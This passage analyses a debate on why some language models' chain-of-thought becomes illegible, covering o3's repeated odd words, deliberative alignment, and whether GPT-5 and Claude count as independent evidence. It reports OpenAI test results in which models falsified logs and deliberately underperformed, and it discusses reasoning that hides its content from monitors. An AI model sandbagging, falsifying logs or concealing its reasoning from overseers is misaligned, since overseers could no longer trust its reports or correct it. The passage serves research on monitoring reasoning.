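OpenAI deliberately trained o3 on reasoning text, and this seems to have made the text worse. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the company used *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to reason explicitly through written safety rules before it answers. Schoen says the method applied supervised fine-tuning directly to the chain of thought.

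Schoen originally blamed o3's repetition on the reinforcement learning that built its capabilities, but changed that view after seeing samples from before safety training, in which passages like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer. This surprised Schoen, who had understood from OpenAI's papers that safety training had little effect on legibility.

However, the odd words appeared before safety training. Samples that OpenAI published from late in the capabilities training include "They can inspect vantage of conversation" and a reference to a reward that "makes illusions". So safety training probably made the model more likely to get stuck repeating such words, rather than introducing them, possibly because the supervised examples contained the same words and taught the model to write them more often. No one has published evidence for that explanation or figures for how often the loops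 occurred at each stage, and Schoen could release only a few full transcripts.

The content of the reasoning also changed, in a direction that depended on the scenario. OpenAI compared the last checkpoint of this capabilities training with the released o3. In a test where the model could falsify logs, reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test that gave the model a reason to underperform, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the large drop in the log test happened because o3 had better motives or because it had stopped writing its thoughts down.

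nostalgebraist uses o3 to question the inference about Claude. If deliberate training on o3's reasoning made it less readable, to everyone's surprise, it's hard to be confident that accidental exposure made Claude's more readable. Schoen replies that these are different kinds of pressure. Supervised fine-tuning caused loops in o3's case, while reinforcement learning against a grader that can see the reasoning is known to cause concealment.

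The distinction is sound, and Schoen's reply supports the view that Claude's reasoning may leave things out, but it does much less to explain why that reasoning is in full sentences.

### Whether o3's strange words do anything

1a3orn's view that the oddities are defects depends on whether they help the model. nostalgebraist tested this informally by asking o3 what "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" meant. o3 tried ciphers, synonyms and word lengths. Then it fell into a loop of the same kind of text, repeating one 14-word phrase 14 times, and never mentioned that it was producing what it was trying to interpret.

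To nostalgebraist, this suggests that the words have no stable meaning for the model. Schoen objects that a model might use a word in its reasoning even if it can't explain the word when it sees it in a prompt. The objection is reasonable, because having a habit doesn't guarantee being able to describe it. But in this experiment the analysis and the loop were in the same chain of thought, so the difference between prompt and reasoning can't explain all of o3's confusion.

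The repetition could also help slightly without meaning anything. Anthropic believes that recent Claude models gain a little from filler such as "1 2 3" in place of their reasoning, because the network can do some extra computation while it processes the tokens. The gain doesn't extend to reasoning in which each step depends on the last. If o3 benefits from repetition in this way, any other words would work equally well.

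Single words are harder to dismiss than long repetitions. Schoen thinks o3 often uses "Myself" for the part of the model that writes the reasoning, as opposed to "ChatGPT", which gives the answer. nostalgebraist had the same idea at first but became less sure. One of OpenAI's samples contains "Myself (analysis channel)", which supports Schoen's reading, and a little later "Myself as ChatGPT", which supports nostalgebraist's doubt. Schoen thinks the long repetitions are almost certainly useless but that it would be a mistake to delete every "Myself" or "Redwood". nostalgebraist largely agrees, and expects that removing the words from the current model would do some damage. A word can be useful to a model that has come to rely on it, even if the model would have done better without ever learning it.

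### Counting GPT-5 as evidence

GPT-5 shares some of o3's strangest words. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI saved time by training the GPT-5 models on o3's reasoning, and says that treating them and o3 as independent cases of drift would count the same evidence twice.

Suppose that drift in one model, such as o3, triples the odds that semantic drift is the default. Counting GPT-5 as well would raise the factor to nine if it had drifted independently, but the factor would stay at three if its drift was copied from o3.

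A commenter in the exchange suggests another explanation, that o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may have had the same base model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either explanation. The commenter also asked why OpenAI wouldn't filter o3's reasoning before using it. 1a3orn guesses that the company filtered lightly and was reluctant to do more. If nearly every o3 transcript had something odd in it, as the commenter suggests, removing all the odd ones would have left little data.

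GPT-5.3-Codex may be better evidence for Schoen. Its frequent non-Latin script was new, so it's unlikely to have come from o3's transcripts. Schoen points out that nobody who attributed o3's language to a one-off training fault had predicted this. But this is only one more case from the same company, and the foreign words often kept their normal meaning, so they aren't an example of semantic drift.

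The same problem applies to Claude's readability. If each generation learned from the transcripts of the last, six readable versions of Claude are closer to one observation than to six. Some readable models from other companies may not be independent either, because their developers could have trained on R1's public reasoning. nostalgebraist's list of readable models therefore probably contains fewer independent cases than models.

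### What each account rules out

nostalgebraist's main complaint about Schoen's account is that no model could count against it. When a model's reasoning is strange, that is evidence of drift, and when it's readable, the lab must have intervened. Schoen first cited Jose's results as evidence that R1 was illegible. When nostalgebraist said that R1 was normally readable, Schoen answered that DeepSeek had trained it to be.

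The complaint is fair for finished models whose training is secret. Schoen says that Gemini and Grok should count as no evidence either way, which is consistent, but then their readability supports neither Schoen's account nor nostalgebraist's. Schoen's account does rule out words keeping their meanings through a long run that rewards only answers and puts no pressure on the text. Nobody has published such a run and checked whether meanings changed. In Google's small run, talk of reward hacking stayed roughly constant, but Google tracked only one group of words. R1-Zero did become hard to read, but DeepSeek described mixed languages and poor formatting, not changed meanings.

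Schoen objects that the rival accounts were fitted after the fact, with a separate explanation for each unreadable model, such as a bad host for R1 or a bad training set-up for o3. Schoen compares this to adding epicycles. nostalgebraist admits that calling GPT-5.3-Codex typical OpenAI weirdness is an after-the-fact explanation. For R1, however, nostalgebraist blamed the host before testing that explanation, and the re-run showed it was right.

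A strict version of nostalgebraist's account would rule out large drift in models that start out readable, but results from small models already contradict it. The SPAR models had learned from R1's readable reasoning but wrote gibberish when the sampling was random enough, and DeepSeek's test model gradually mixed languages more despite its cold start. These results are consistent with a looser version, in which a good start usually keeps reasoning readable under sensible settings, but testing it requires specifying in advance which settings are sensible.

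nostalgebraist did propose a test using Claude. Anthropic had said it stopped direct training on the reasoning with the Claude 4.5 models, though they still learned from older transcripts. If readable text needs constant pressure, later models should have become harder to read, and nostalgebraist saw no sign that they had. The leaks spoiled this test for Opus 4.6 and the models after it. Greenblatt guesses that all of Anthropic's models have had leaks, but Anthropic hasn't reported any for Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5.

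o3's training run is evidence against 1a3orn's claim that midtraining dictates the style. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common during reinforcement learning, and the published account mentions no midtraining in between. 1a3orn can reply that a few items of jargon don't amount to a new style, and that OpenAI studied only part of the capabilities training. The few published samples from OpenAI's later models seem to support 1a3orn's prediction that the company would eventually drop the strange words. But Schoen expects the same change, and would take it as a sign that OpenAI had started to train on the reasoning text.

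Much of the dispute is about what counts as an intervention. Schoen considers R1's readable examples a countermeasure against drift, while nostalgebraist considers them a good starting point. Both expect the examples to help, but they disagree about whether the help lasts once the pressure stops. Mythos Preview could provide some evidence, because its leaks were confined to three areas, which included office tasks but not coding. If continuing pressure keeps Claude readable, its reasoning should be at least slightly clearer on office tasks than on coding, unless the effect spread from one to the other.

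nostalgebraist has also made a forecast that doesn't depend on anyone's training secrets: Claude will never become as illegible as o3. If Anthropic fixes its leaks and a later Claude starts writing about "watchers" anyway, a good starting point won't have been enough.
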